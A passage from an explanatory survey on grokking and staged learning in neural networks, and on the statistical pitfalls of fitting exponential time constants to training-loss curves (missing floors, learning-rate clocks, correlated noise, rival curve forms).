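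*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) replaces exact match with a continuous score, the model's highest loss on any single token of the answer. Scores from different runs of models trained on addition still fell into two separate groups. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) compares the log-probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For most kinds of grammar, this difference and accuracy grew over the same stretch of training, while the overall training loss fell smoothly.

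*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes that the abilities in Schaeffer and colleagues' plots "evaporate" under other metrics, and criticises their BIG-Bench analysis for setting a very high bar for emergence. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some, but not all, reported jumps.

Anyone who claims that a network learns in stages should therefore report a continuous score alongside accuracy on the same examples. If that score improves steadily while accuracy jumps, the jump is weak evidence of a new stage. If the score also stays flat and then improves, the threshold used to compute accuracy is not the cause of the jump.

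### When the test loss rises first

The linear student does not match the original grokking experiment. In the division run of Power and colleagues, validation loss rose for most of the delay before it fell. The linear student's test loss can only fall, whatever accuracy threshold is chosen, because every mode's contribution to it shrinks at every step.

But a rise and fall in test loss doesn't rule out every linear model. In *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2025) found this pattern in a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy loss. Their data form two clouds with opposite labels, cleanly separated along one axis and noisy along all the others. They show that this problem is equivalent to a simpler one, in which a single cloud of N points in d dimensions all have the same label. The model computes S·x + b, where x is the input, S is a list of weights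 and b is a constant.

Since every label is the same, the general solution is to make b so large, with the appropriate sign, that the input no longer matters. The overfitting solution instead relies on S, using a direction along which all the training points happen to lie on the same side of the origin. For large random datasets, such a direction almost certainly exists if d/N is above ½ and almost certainly doesn't if it is below. The classifier eventually generalises perfectly when d/N is below ½, but never does when it is above.

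Grokking happens when d/N is just below ½. No direction fits all the points, but some come close, so S grows large before it levels off. New points have different noise, and a large S turns that noise into confident wrong answers, which raises the test loss. Meanwhile, b keeps growing slowly. Once it outweighs S, the test loss falls and test accuracy rises. The delay grows without limit only if d/N approaches ½ and the noise also gets stronger.

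The competition between S and b produces the whole pattern with one unchanging training rule and no new features. Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking generally occurs near a critical point like this one, where the long-run outcome switches between overfitting and generalising. But their own model generalises fully only on clean data. When they added noise along the axis that separates the classes, final accuracy stayed below 100% and the test loss eventually rose again.

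### What fixed features cannot learn

A more serious objection is that these linear models have no features to learn. Training only adjusts the weights on inputs that already contain the necessary features, whereas a network trained on modular addition receives unrelated symbols.

A linear model can't solve that task. Given two numbers a and b, it scores each possible answer by adding one amount that depends on a and another that depends on b. If one number is fixed and the other runs through all its values, the correct answer takes every possible value once, and so does the answer one higher. Summed over the whole table, the correct answers therefore get the same total score as the answers that are one too high, so the model can't rank the correct answer first for every pair.

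More flexible models with fixed features also do poorly on modular tasks. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) reports that networks whose features stay random, including infinitely wide ones in a standard theoretical limit, do not grok on these tasks. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) shows that modular addition is inherently hard for kernel models, which combine a fixed set of features. It also gives evidence that networks generalise once they stop behaving like kernel models. The proof concerns squared error, though, and a model with a large squared error can in principle still rank every correct answer first.

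*Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) describes a kernel method that updates its features during training and groks modular arithmetic. Kernel methods given features with the right structure from the start also solve the task. The late improvement in this setting depends entirely on learning the features, so fixed modes converging at different speeds can't fully explain it.

However, learning a feature can itself be a smooth process. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) study a model whose inputs contain one weak feature that always reveals the label and many noise features. The noise features happen to correlate with some of the training labels, so the model can quickly use them to fit much of the training data. The weight on the useful feature is the product of two adjustable numbers. When both are small, each slows the other's growth, and the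 product follows an S-shaped curve with a long, nearly flat start.

The delay is inversely proportional to the strength of the useful feature, and it grows as the initial weight on that feature shrinks. It occurs even without weight decay, and too much weight decay keeps the model from reaching the target accuracy at all. When there are almost as many noise features as training examples, a further delay occurs. The model may have largely learned the useful feature, but its remaining weights on the noise still spoil its predictions. A late rise in test accuracy can therefore mean that the model is learning the feature or that it is reducing its weights on the noise, and Gning and Dohmatob warn that the learning curves can look much the same.

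The same equations describe this model throughout training, yet it goes from relying on noise to relying on the feature that determines the label. That is arguably a change in what it has learned, so smooth dynamics can produce a qualitative change. But this model only has to amplify a useful feature that is already in the input, whereas a network that learns modular addition has to build its features first.

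## What learning in real stages predicts

In the linear models of the previous section, the output is a weighted sum of fixed features, so each mode's error shrinks fastest at the first step. With a second layer, the output depends on products of weights, and a mode can stay almost unlearned for a long time before the network learns it quickly. Researchers have solved the training equations exactly for some of these networks, so the evidence for stages does not depend on how a curve looks.

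### Modes that switch on in turn

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear operation between them. Such a network can compute only what a one-layer linear network can, but it learns differently. They assumed squared error and inputs that vary equally and independently in every direction.

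A mode in this setting pairs a pattern in the inputs with the pattern in the outputs that it predicts. Its strength, s, measures how closely the two go together in the training data. In a two-layer network, the learned strength of a mode, a, is the product of a weight leading into the hidden layer and a weight leading out of it. Gradient descent changes each of these weights in proportion to the other, so both start slowly, as in Gning and Dohmatob's model. If the two weights start out equal, then

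τ·da/dt = 2a(s − a)

and the solution is an S-curve:

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)·exp(−2st/τ))

Here a₀ is the starting value and τ is 1/η. A one-layer network would learn every mode of the same data with the time constant τ, so any difference in speed between modes comes from the second layer. While a is small, it grows exponentially. It reaches half its final value at

t = (τ/2s)·ln(s/a₀ − 1)

Suppose the data have a strong mode with s = 3 and a weak one with s = 1, and both start at a₀ = 0.001. The strong mode is half learned at 1.33τ and the weak one at 3.45τ. The loss in the table is half the sum of (s − a)² over the two modes.

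| Time | Strong mode (target 3) | Weak mode (target 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 0.5τ | 0.02 | 0.003 | 4.9 |
| 1.33τ | 1.5 | 0.01 | 1.6 |
| 2τ | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3.45τ | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 5τ | 3.0 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

The loss barely changes at first, drops by about 90%, slows down near 0.5, and then drops again. The loss at the slowdown comes almost entirely from the weak mode, which has been growing all along but is still too small to reduce the loss much.

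With these numbers, the plateau between the drops is short. The strong mode is 90% learned at 1.70τ, and the weak one is 10% learned at 2.35τ. Starting both modes at 0.000001 lengthens this gap from 0.65τ to about 3τ, but each mode still takes as long to rise from 10% to 90%. Smaller starting weights therefore lengthen the plateaus without making the drops less steep.

On a plateau, the network is near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead to a lower loss. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves that the network stays near each saddle for a time proportional to the logarithm of 1 over the starting size of the weights, then moves to the next in a time that does not grow as the starting size shrinks. Between moves, it reproduces only the strongest modes. Each plateau therefore corresponds to a definite part of the task, although the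 same equations govern the whole run.

The exact solution also requires starting weights that keep the modes from interfering with one another. But when Saxe and colleagues started linear networks from small random weights, the formula still described the learning curves reasonably well. The same was true for networks with a nonlinear activation function trained on the same task, though they warned that the nonlinear result probably depends on the problem.

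Proofs for more realistic networks are still incomplete. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists results for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks with particular training data, but describes the full course of training in deeper networks as an open problem. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) reports that experiments have found several plateaus in deep ReLU networks too. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) argues that the picture of learning in stages applies best early in training and in simple settings, because in larger networks the jumps mix with noisy effects across many dimensions.

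### Components that need each other

The same S-curve appears whenever a task needs several parts of a network to be right at the same time. Suppose the network has to reproduce a table whose entry in row i and column j is aᵢbⱼ. It models the table as xᵢyⱼ, with two adjustable lists of numbers, x and y. Gradient descent on the squared error changes x as follows:

dx/dt = a(b·y) − x|y|²

The first term pushes x towards the correct list, a, but its size depends on b·y, the overlap between y and its target, b. The second term shrinks x. The equation for y is the same, with x and y swapped and a and b swapped.

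If x and y start out random with 100 entries each, each one typically overlaps with its target by only about a tenth of its length, so the shrinking term dominates at first. It removes the random parts of x and y, which lowers the loss a little, and then the loss levels off. During this plateau, the correct part of each list strengthens the signal to the other. Both correct parts grow exponentially from a small value, and the loss drops when they become large enough to affect the output.

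More components make the contrast sharper. If a task needs four components and each is 10% in place, the signal to any one of them is roughly 0.1³, or a thousandth of its full strength. When each is 50% in place, the signal is an eighth. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a sequence, has four matrices that must fit together like this. But a slow start followed by a sudden drop is not guaranteed. If the target contains many components, random starting values are more likely to match some of them already, and drops at different times blur together.

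Dependence between components can also determine the order in which a network learns them. In a "staircase" target such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, each term multiplies the previous one by a new input, so a network that has learned one term can learn the next more easily. According to *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026), the largest jump in degree along the staircase determines how long the whole sequence takes. A target that goes straight from x₁ to x₁x₂x₃x₄ should therefore have a much longer plateau.

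### How many drops add up to a smooth curve

Many sudden drops can add up to a smooth loss curve, as Kangaslahti and colleagues noted. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) showed how, using a collection of small tasks called multitask sparse parity. Each input specifies one task and contains a string of random bits, 32 in most of the experiments. The network has to find the three bits that matter for that task and determine whether an odd number of them are 1s. Some tasks are much more common than others. In one example, the frequency of the k-th task is proportional to 1/k^1.6.

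In their mathematical model, the learned strength of each task follows the same S-curve as a mode in a deep linear network, and the task's frequency determines how fast the curve rises. The model takes about 3 times as long to learn the second task as the first, and about 40 times as long to learn the tenth. Rarer tasks also contribute less to the loss. When the model learns the 100th task, the remaining loss falls by about 0.6%, and it learns the next task after about 1.6% more training. As the drops shrink and the intervals between them grow, the loss follows a power law, proportional to T^−0.375 after T training steps. Doubling the training time cuts the loss by about 23%.

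The power law doesn't require the steps to be separate. The gap between the kth task and the next grows as k^0.6, but the time it takes to learn the kth task grows as k^1.6, so the later tasks overlap. A second derivation that doesn't assume separate steps gives the same exponent. The total loss therefore can't show whether the tasks were learned one at a time or many at once. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) notes that the loss curve is smooth only if there are many tasks.

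Nam and colleagues tested the model on a two-layer network. They fitted a single constant to a network trained on one task, then used it to predict when each of five tasks would appear in a network trained on all of them. The tasks appeared at about the predicted times, but the network took longer than predicted to finish learning them, because several neurons contribute to each task and learn at different speeds. In a transformer, the tasks also appeared at times that followed the predicted power law.

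This is good evidence about when skills appear but weaker evidence about how networks find them, because the mathematical model starts with the solution to every task and only has to scale it up. Nam and colleagues speculate that real networks also discover features in stages, but leave this for future work.

### From lazy to rich training

These plateaus are all in the training loss, but a network that groks has already fitted its training data when the long delay before it generalizes begins. A staged account of grokking therefore has to explain what changes after that. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues propose that the network first fits the data using its initial features, in a "lazy" regime, and later learns better features, in a "rich" one.

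In the lazy regime, the weights w move so little that the output for an input x stays close to a linear approximation around the starting weights w₀:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀)

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) gives the sensitivity of the output to each weight. These sensitivities act as features, and because they stay fixed, the network behaves like the linear models of the previous section. The neural tangent kernel measures how similar the sensitivities are for each pair of inputs. In the rich regime, the sensitivities change, and so does the kernel.

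In the main example, the target is the square of a weighted sum of D inputs. A network that keeps its initial features needs a number of examples that grows as D² to generalise, while one that learns features can do so with a number that grows only as D. Kumar and colleagues chose a dataset between these sizes and used plain gradient descent without weight decay. The network began by fitting the data with linear features, which are useless for this target, and its test loss rose. After one or two thousand epochs, its weights began to line up with the right combination of inputs, and the test loss fell. This account therefore reproduces the rise in test loss, which the linear student could not.

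For grokking to occur, the initial features must suit the task poorly, the dataset must be large enough for the network to generalise eventually but not so large that it generalises immediately, and training must start in the lazy regime. To test the first condition, Kumar and colleagues replaced the labels with patterns that the initial features capture less and less well. The network generalised at once on the easiest pattern, grokked on the 70th, and never generalised on the 100th.

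They controlled laziness by multiplying the network's output by a constant. With a large constant, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, so the features hardly change. Lowering the constant made grokking disappear on handwritten digits, even though the initial weight norm stayed the same. On their account, large initial weights produce grokking by making training lazy. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal role of the weight norm as unclear.

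The evidence from transformers is more disputed. Kumar and colleagues also removed grokking from a one-layer transformer trained with AdamW by lowering the output constant to 0.15. Singh and colleagues object to the usual practice in such comparisons of dividing the learning rate by the square of the constant. That rule suits plain gradient descent on squared error, but Adam already corrects for the size of the gradients. With AdamW, a constant of 0.15 would therefore raise the effective learning rate about 44-fold, and the effect of weight decay with it. When Singh and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, the trend reversed, and networks with larger constants generalised sooner.

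Singh and colleagues also found that the transformer's internal features changed throughout training, including while it was fitting the training data. This is evidence against a clean switch from fixed to changing features, though only for modular addition with adaptive optimisers. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) likewise revises the account, describing feature learning as slow but active from the start, with the network's final layer biased towards the training data until the features are good enough to support generalisation.

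### A proof that training can switch

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) proved in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* that a sharp switch can happen under stricter conditions. The proof assumes that the network is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. It also assumes that the starting weights are larger than usual by a big factor α, the initial output is zero, and weight decay λ is small but not zero.

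While the weights are large, a tiny change in their direction is enough to fit the training data. Weight decay shrinks the weights roughly as α·exp(−λt), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. It barely changes their direction, so the network still behaves like a model with fixed features. Around t = (ln α)/λ, the weights become too small for a tiny change in direction to fit the data, so their direction has to change substantially. Training then moves towards a solution that fits the data with small weights.

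The proof shows that the switch happens between (1 − c)(ln α)/λ and (1 + c)(ln α)/λ, where c can be any small positive fraction as long as α is large enough. The switch is therefore short compared with the wait before it, but it may still take many steps. The late solution satisfies only the first-order conditions for having the smallest possible weights, so the general theorem doesn't guarantee that it generalises.

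Lyu and colleagues trained a network on 256 examples, each with 100,000 inputs, only three of which determined the label. The early solution spreads its weights over all the inputs. By standard bounds, ignoring constant factors, it would need about 300,000 examples to generalise. The late solution concentrates its weights on a few inputs and would need about 100. As expected, the network fitted the training data quickly and reached 100% test accuracy much later.

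The same theory predicts the reverse of grokking, called "misgrokking". On data generated to suit the early solution, test accuracy reached 100% and later fell to nearly 50%. This is strong evidence that the two periods of training favour different solutions, and that the later one is not just a more complete version of the earlier one. Without weight decay, networks in this setting can still generalise perfectly in the end, but the change is no longer sharp.

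Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, explain what could drive feature learning after the network has fitted its data. With squared error, weight decay keeps pulling the outputs towards zero, so a small training error always remains. In a two-layer network, if Λ is the strength with which the kernel represents some component of the target, the share of that component left as error is about

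2λ/(Λ + 2λ)

with λ in matching units. This is 2% when Λ is 98λ, but 50% when Λ is only 2λ. The components that the current features represent worst therefore keep the most error. If this error strengthens the corresponding features, as Pracher and colleagues assume, the features improve even though training accuracy is already perfect. On addition modulo 97, they found that periodic structure suited to the task grew stronger in the kernel between steps 3,000 and 20,000, mostly after training accuracy had levelled off.

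In their theory, feature strength grows smoothly and nothing inside the network changes suddenly. Accuracy still jumps if many test margins cross zero at about the same time, as in Amir's model.

### What would tell the accounts apart

Some common observations fit every account. Pracher and colleagues point out that a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ), which reflects slow drift under weight decay, occurs in models with fixed features and in models that learn them. Large initial weights lengthen the delay in both the linear student and lazy networks. Shrinking the initial weights is more informative, because only modes that grow from near zero should then have longer plateaus.

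A direct test of feature learning is to train a copy of the network that keeps its initial features, using the linear approximation above. New features are not needed to explain the delay if the copy also generalises late, but they are needed if only the full network ever generalises.

| Measurement | Fixed features learned at different speeds | Modes that grow from small weights | Shift from lazy to rich training |
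|---|---|---|---|
| Growth before the drop | Each mode's error falls from the first step, fastest at the start | The next mode grows exponentially while the loss is nearly flat | Features suited to the task strengthen after the network has fitted its training data |
| Dependence on initialisation | Larger initial errors lengthen the delay; small weights create no plateau | Smaller weights lengthen the plateaus but leave the drops as steep | Larger weights or outputs lengthen the delay; a small enough output scale removes it |
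| Order of learning | Depends on how the inputs vary along each feature, whatever the labels | Stronger or more frequent relations between inputs and labels come first | What the initial features capture well comes first, then what requires new features |
| Internal features | No change; a copy with fixed features behaves the same way | Each plateau has a definite set of learned modes, and each drop adds to it | The kernel comes to match the task; a copy with fixed features fails to generalise |

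## Fitting a time constant to a training curve

Several of these predictions are about speed. If a network only reweights fixed features, each mode decays at the same rate throughout training, whereas a network that changes its features can speed up or slow down. To test this on a recorded run, an analyst usually fits the exponential L(t) = c + A·exp(−t/τ) to all or part of the noisy training curve. The fit requires several choices, and a poor one can change τ more than tenfold.

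### Which quantity to fit

Gradient descent reduces training loss directly, so the shape of the training loss curve is the best understood in theory. But in a run that groks, training loss is already near its minimum when the network begins to generalize. Test loss measures generalization more directly, but it often rises first, and an exponential can describe only the decline after its peak.

The weight norm is smoother than either, and weight decay alone gives it a known time constant of 1/(ηλ). The squared norm falls twice as fast, so a paper has to state which one it fitted. In full-batch gradient descent, the size of the weight updates falls to zero as training settles, which leaves no floor to estimate. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* that this fails for AdamW, whose updates don't shrink along with the gradient.

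Accuracy is a poor metric for fitting a time constant because scoring each action as right or wrong can turn an exponential curve into an S-shaped one (Novikov, 2026, *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*).

### Which clock to use

A time constant measured in training steps depends on the learning rate, because each step changes the weights less when the rate is lower. For a mode with curvature ν, the distance from the best value decays with a time constant of τ = 1/(ην) steps, where η is the learning rate. Halving η therefore doubles τ, even though the task and the network are the same. If a schedule halves the learning rate at step 3,000, a fit against raw steps will give one time constant before that step and another, twice as long, after it.

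The remedy is to measure time by the accumulated learning rate:

T = η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₜ

When time is measured as the sum of the learning rate η over training steps, the mode's time constant is 1/ν for any learning-rate schedule. For example, a τ of 1,000 steps at η = 0.001 becomes 1 unit, as does a τ of 2,000 steps at η = 0.0005.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, call this quantity "intrinsic time" and use it to predict whole loss curves. They studied a model with fixed features, trained by SGD on a stream of fresh, noisy examples. With a constant learning rate, the loss above its irreducible minimum is the sum of three terms, up to constant factors:

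M^(−a) + T^(−s) + σ²η/B

The first term is the error that remains because the model has only M features, where a depends on the task. The second is the part still to be learned, which shrinks with intrinsic time at a rate that depends on how hard the task is for those features. The third is noise from training on small batches, where σ² is the variance of the label noise and B is the batch size.

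Because of the noise term, changing the clock can't remove every effect of the schedule. Cutting the learning rate tenfold makes the noise settle at a tenth of its previous level, so the loss can drop as the old noise fades, even if the model learns nothing new about the task. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the trade-off in which a lower rate adds less fresh noise but slows both learning and the fading of earlier noise. A bend that follows a scheduled cut in the learning rate is therefore weak evidence of a new stage. It is safest to fit only stretches with a constant learning rate, or to include the noise term in the fitted curve.

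Li and colleagues' formula closely matched simulations of the fixed-feature model under three schedules. They also used the same functional form to fit and predict loss curves of language models with 0.1 to 1 billion parameters. These results support using the form to describe those curves in practice, but they don't support the assumption that language models have fixed features.

Momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, also speeds up grokking. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives a grokking time proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ) for linear models with weak weight decay, where β is the share carried over. Raising β from 0 to 0.9 would make grokking about ten times as fast.

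Real runs follow such rules only roughly. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, successive cuts in the learning rate, mostly by about half, multiplied the mean grokking time by 2.10, 3.00, 6.76 and 2.81. A lower learning rate may also change the weight norm at which the network memorises, and rescaling the time axis does not correct for that.

### The window

An analyst who chooses the first and last steps of a fit by eye can usually find a stretch that looks exponential. It is better to set a rule beforehand, such as "from the memorisation step to the end of the run", and apply it to every run.

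Truong and colleagues fitted the logarithm of the squared weight norm between the memorisation step and the grokking step. This window is clearly defined, but it excludes runs that never grok and ends before the norm settles at its floor. For one-layer transformers, they report a median R² (the share of the variation that a fit accounts for) of 0.97 over 39 fits. They kept only fits with an R² above 0.9, so the median could not have been below 0.9.

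The window must also be long enough, and several time constants is a sensible minimum. Over a stretch much shorter than τ, an exponential is almost a straight line, so the data determine its slope but not τ and the floor separately. Even after 3τ, the curve is still above the floor by 5% of its starting distance.

### The missing floor

The floor causes the largest errors. Suppose the loss follows a single exponential with a time constant of exactly 1,000 steps and a floor of 0.1:

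L = 0.1 + 0.9·exp(−t/1000)

A common shortcut is to plot the logarithm of the loss and read τ from the slope. This works only if the loss floor c is zero. Otherwise the slope at any step gives a local time constant of τ·L/(L − c), which grows as the loss L approaches c.

| Step | Loss | Time constant from the slope of log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1,110 |
| 1,000 | 0.431 | 1,300 |
| 3,000 | 0.145 | 3,200 |
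| 5,000 | 0.106 | 17,500 |

A straight line through the log loss at steps 0 and 1,000 gives τ = 1,190. A line through steps 3,000 and 5,000 gives τ = 6,400. An analyst who made both fits might report a fast stage followed by a slow one, even though the curve has only one time constant.

A small error in the floor also matters late in the run. With an assumed floor of 0.09, the local time constant at step 5,000 is still about 2,650. If the run stops too soon, the lowest observed loss is too high to use as the floor and makes the time constant too small. In a run that ends at step 3,000, that floor would be 0.145, and the local time constant at step 2,000 would be about 630.

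It is usually best to estimate the floor together with A and τ. Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026) show how much this can help in *Symmetry without a manifold*. They trained small networks on modular addition and fitted the final test loss against the number of hidden units rather than training time, but the same problem arises. Without a floor, the fitted decay rate changed by up to 105% depending on where they cut off the data. With a floor, it changed by 0.3% when they dropped the one or two widest networks. It fell by 11% when they dropped three, because no points were left on the flat part of the curve to determine the floor.

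They also discarded any fit whose floor was more than three times the lowest observed loss, and any set of networks that had not learned the task, defined as test accuracy below 99% at the largest width. The second rule accounted for almost all the rejections. With the strongest weight decay, one fit had an R² of 0.996 although the networks had barely learned anything, because a smooth, nearly flat curve is easy to fit.

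### Fitting the loss or its logarithm

Ordinary least squares chooses the curve that minimises the sum of squared errors. Fitting the loss itself gives most weight to the early part of the curve, where the values are large, and suits noise of constant size. If the noise shrinks in proportion to the loss, fitting the logarithm suits it better, because a 10% error then counts the same at a loss of 0.001 as at a loss of 1.

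Kam and colleagues used the logarithm of the loss because their losses spanned four and a half orders of magnitude. On the raw scale, the two or three narrowest networks would have almost entirely determined the fit, and the floor would have had no influence.

Subtracting an estimated floor c from the loss L and fitting a line to ln(L − c) fails near the end of the curve, where L − c is tiny. In the example above, L − c is 0.006 at step 5,000, so noise of the same size can make it zero or negative, which leaves the logarithm undefined. Fitting ln(c + A·exp(−t/τ)) to ln L avoids this problem because it doesn't subtract the floor from the measured loss.

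### Rival forms

A good fit to one exponential means little until the analyst has tried other curves on the same data. Four are worth comparing.

| Form | Formula | Parameters | What could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exponential | c + A·exp(−t/τ) | 3 | One mode, or several with similar speeds |
| Two exponentials | c + A₁·exp(−t/τ₁) + A₂·exp(−t/τ₂) | 5 | A fast and a slow mode, both shrinking from the start |
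| Power law | c + A·t^(−γ) | 3 | Many modes with widely spread speeds |
| Change point | One exponential up to step t\*, then another that starts where the first ends and has the same floor | 5 | A change in the speed of learning at t\* |

The comparison between the two-exponential model and the change-point model is the most relevant to whether a network learns in stages. Both models have five parameters and allow a fast and a slow part, but only the change-point model has a moment at which something changes.

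The list includes a power law because many separate things learned at different speeds can together produce one, as the tasks of Nam and colleagues did. In Li and colleagues' model, every mode shrinks exponentially, but the slower modes dominate the loss later, and their sum follows T^(−s). *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) derives a power law in the same way, from features whose frequencies follow a power law.

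Novikov argues that the shape of a learning curve mainly reflects how often different situations occur. If 1,000 situations are equally common and the learner masters each one the first time it appears, the share it hasn't mastered falls exponentially, with a time constant τ ≈ 1,000 examples. If the frequencies instead follow a power law, the curve does too. This model doesn't include generalisation from one situation to another, so it can't describe grokking.

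Cross-entropy loss can follow a power law even for a single example. Once the network classifies the example correctly by a large margin m, the loss and the size of its gradient are both about exp(−m). If the margin grows at a rate proportional to that gradient, the loss falls as 1/t. Exponentials fitted to successive pieces of a 1/t curve will have time constants of about 1,000 steps near step 1,000 and 10,000 steps near step 10,000, even though the underlying process has not changed.

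### Choosing between them

A form with more parameters nearly always fits more closely, so a fair comparison has to charge for them. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) does this by adding 2 for each parameter to a measure of the error, and the form with the lowest total wins. For least squares with n data points, k parameters and a sum of squared errors RSS,

AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces 2k with k·ln n, which is a heavier charge once n is 8 or more.

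For addition modulo 47, Kam and colleagues had losses at 14 network widths. A power law fitted to these losses had about 7.4 times the squared error of an exponential. Both had three parameters, including a floor, so their AIC penalties were equal and their AICs differed by 14·ln 7.4, or about 28. The difference was between 25 and 41 for all eight moduli they tried, which strongly supports the exponential over the power law. However, the data did not determine how the exponent depends on the width h. When they replaced h in the exponent with h^α, values of α from 0.75 to 2 all gave an average R² between 0.978 and 0.994, while the fitted rate varied by a factor of 214.

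The best curve to fit depends on the dataset. *On the Dynamics of Inference and Learning* (2022) found that a power law with a floor fitted the loss on handwritten digits well as the amount of training data grew, while an exponential fitted better for a harder set of photographs.

A second test is to fit the early part of the curve and predict the rest. In the example with the missing floor, the line through steps 0 and 1,000 predicts a loss of 0.015 at step 5,000. The true value is 0.106, about seven times as high, which reveals an error that was hard to see in the early data. A prediction can also fail because the network really did change, so a failure calls for further checks to find the cause.

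Searching over every possible t\* gives the change-point form many chances to fit the noise, so counting t\* as a single parameter understates the form's flexibility. One solution is to simulate curves from the best-fitting smooth form, with realistic noise, and count how often the change-point form is still preferred.

### Correlated noise and seeds

AIC and BIC in this form assume that the errors at different points are independent. The errors on a training curve usually aren't, because each measurement comes from nearly the same network as the one before.

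Suppose a log has 10,000 points and adding a second exponential reduces the squared error by 1%. The formula gives an improvement of about 100, far more than the penalty of 4 for two extra parameters. But if the correlation between neighbouring errors is 0.99 and fades steadily with distance, the log contains about as much information as 50 independent points. The improvement is then only about 0.5, which is less than the penalty, so the simpler curve is preferred.

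A quick way to check a fit is to look at the signs of its errors in order. If the signs were random, Kam and colleagues would have expected about eight stretches of same-sign errors across their 14 widths. The power law gave three for every modulus, with the curve above the data, then below, then above, or the reverse. The exponential did better but still failed the test for three of the eight moduli, so it was not an exact description. On a training curve, long stretches of one sign can come from a wrong formula or from correlated noise. Repeating the training with other seeds helps to separate the two, because an error that recurs at the same place in every run points to the formula.

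Each seed needs its own fit. Novikov warns that averaging different learning curves can create a plateau that none of them has, and an average of exponentials with different time constants is not itself an exponential. The spread of τ across fits is a more realistic error bar than the one fitting software reports for a single curve. Where Kam and colleagues' data determined the floor, the fitted rate had a standard deviation of 7.5% across seeds.

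A constant that recurs across seeds can still come from the wrong formula. In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) checked after every epoch whether image classifiers labeled each training image correctly, and fitted an exponential rate of forgetting to each image. The rates from different runs had rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the networks usually relearned an image soon after forgetting it, and fewer than 1% of images showed the one-way decay the formula describes.

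The average R² of 0.55 for one network on one dataset was misleadingly high because it included every image that the network never forgot as a perfect fit. Without those images, the average was −0.05, which is worse than predicting each image's own average. A power law and an exponential with a floor fit little better.

### Tools that rely on exponential fits

Some engineering tools have fitted exponentials to loss curves for years, with no interest in stages. They use them to choose the learning rate.

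AutoLRS (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) divides training into blocks that start at 1,000 steps and get longer. Before each block, it tries ten learning rates, running each for a tenth of the block's length from the same saved copy of the network. It fits a·exp(bt) + c to each short loss curve, predicts the loss at the end of the block, and trains with the rate that has the lowest predicted loss. The fitting method is useful elsewhere too. For any trial value of b, ordinary linear regression gives the best a and c, so the computer only has to search over b.

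AutoLRS assumes that the loss settles exponentially within a block at a reasonable learning rate. Jin and colleagues show a case in which the loss fell, rose and fell again, and they smooth the curve and remove outliers before fitting to reduce the effect of such irregularities. Compared with the original schedules, AutoLRS cut the number of training steps by factors of 1.22 to 1.5 on three standard networks, not counting the steps spent on the search. It fits new constants in every block, so these results show that an exponential predicts the loss well over short ranges, but not whether one time constant describes the whole run.

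*ExpTest* (Chaudhry and Mizuno, 2024) uses the fit to decide when to lower the learning rate. It starts with a high learning rate and fits both an exponential and a straight line to a window of the training loss. If the exponential is not significantly better, it cuts the learning rate to a third and repeats the test. Once it has detected exponential decay, it only checks that the loss is still falling. The window length depends on the starting loss and the learning rate. With a loss of 2.3 and a learning rate of 0.0494, the window is 48 steps, before a correction for small batches.

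The justification for fitting an exponential comes from networks that behave like linear models early in training, when their loss is a sum of many exponentials. Chaudhry and Mizuno approximate that sum with a single exponential and don't claim that the loss follows one exactly. They also treat the significance level as a practical threshold, because neighbouring losses are correlated. When they removed only the exponential test from their tool, accuracy on a standard image task fell by just 0.08%, so the tool's good results there are not evidence that the loss was exponential.

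## Why a good fit does not prove a stage

An exponential can fit a training curve closely, and even predict its next few hundred steps, without describing how the network learns. Prediction is enough for a tool like AutoLRS, which uses it to choose learning rates. But someone who claims that a network learned in stages, first with a time constant of 500 steps and later with one of 5,000, is treating the fitted constants as facts about the network. The fit does not support this claim if very different constants fit the same data equally well, or if one unchanging process can produce both values.

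### Different constants, nearly the same curve

The mathematician Cornelius Lanczos discussed the standard example in 1956. NIST's *Lanczos1*, a dataset that the US standards institute publishes for testing fitting software, contains 24 values of his function:

f(x) = 0.0951·exp(−x) + 0.8607·exp(−3x) + 1.5576·exp(−5x)

A sum of only two exponentials comes very close to it:

g(x) = 2.202·exp(−4.45x) + 0.305·exp(−1.58x)

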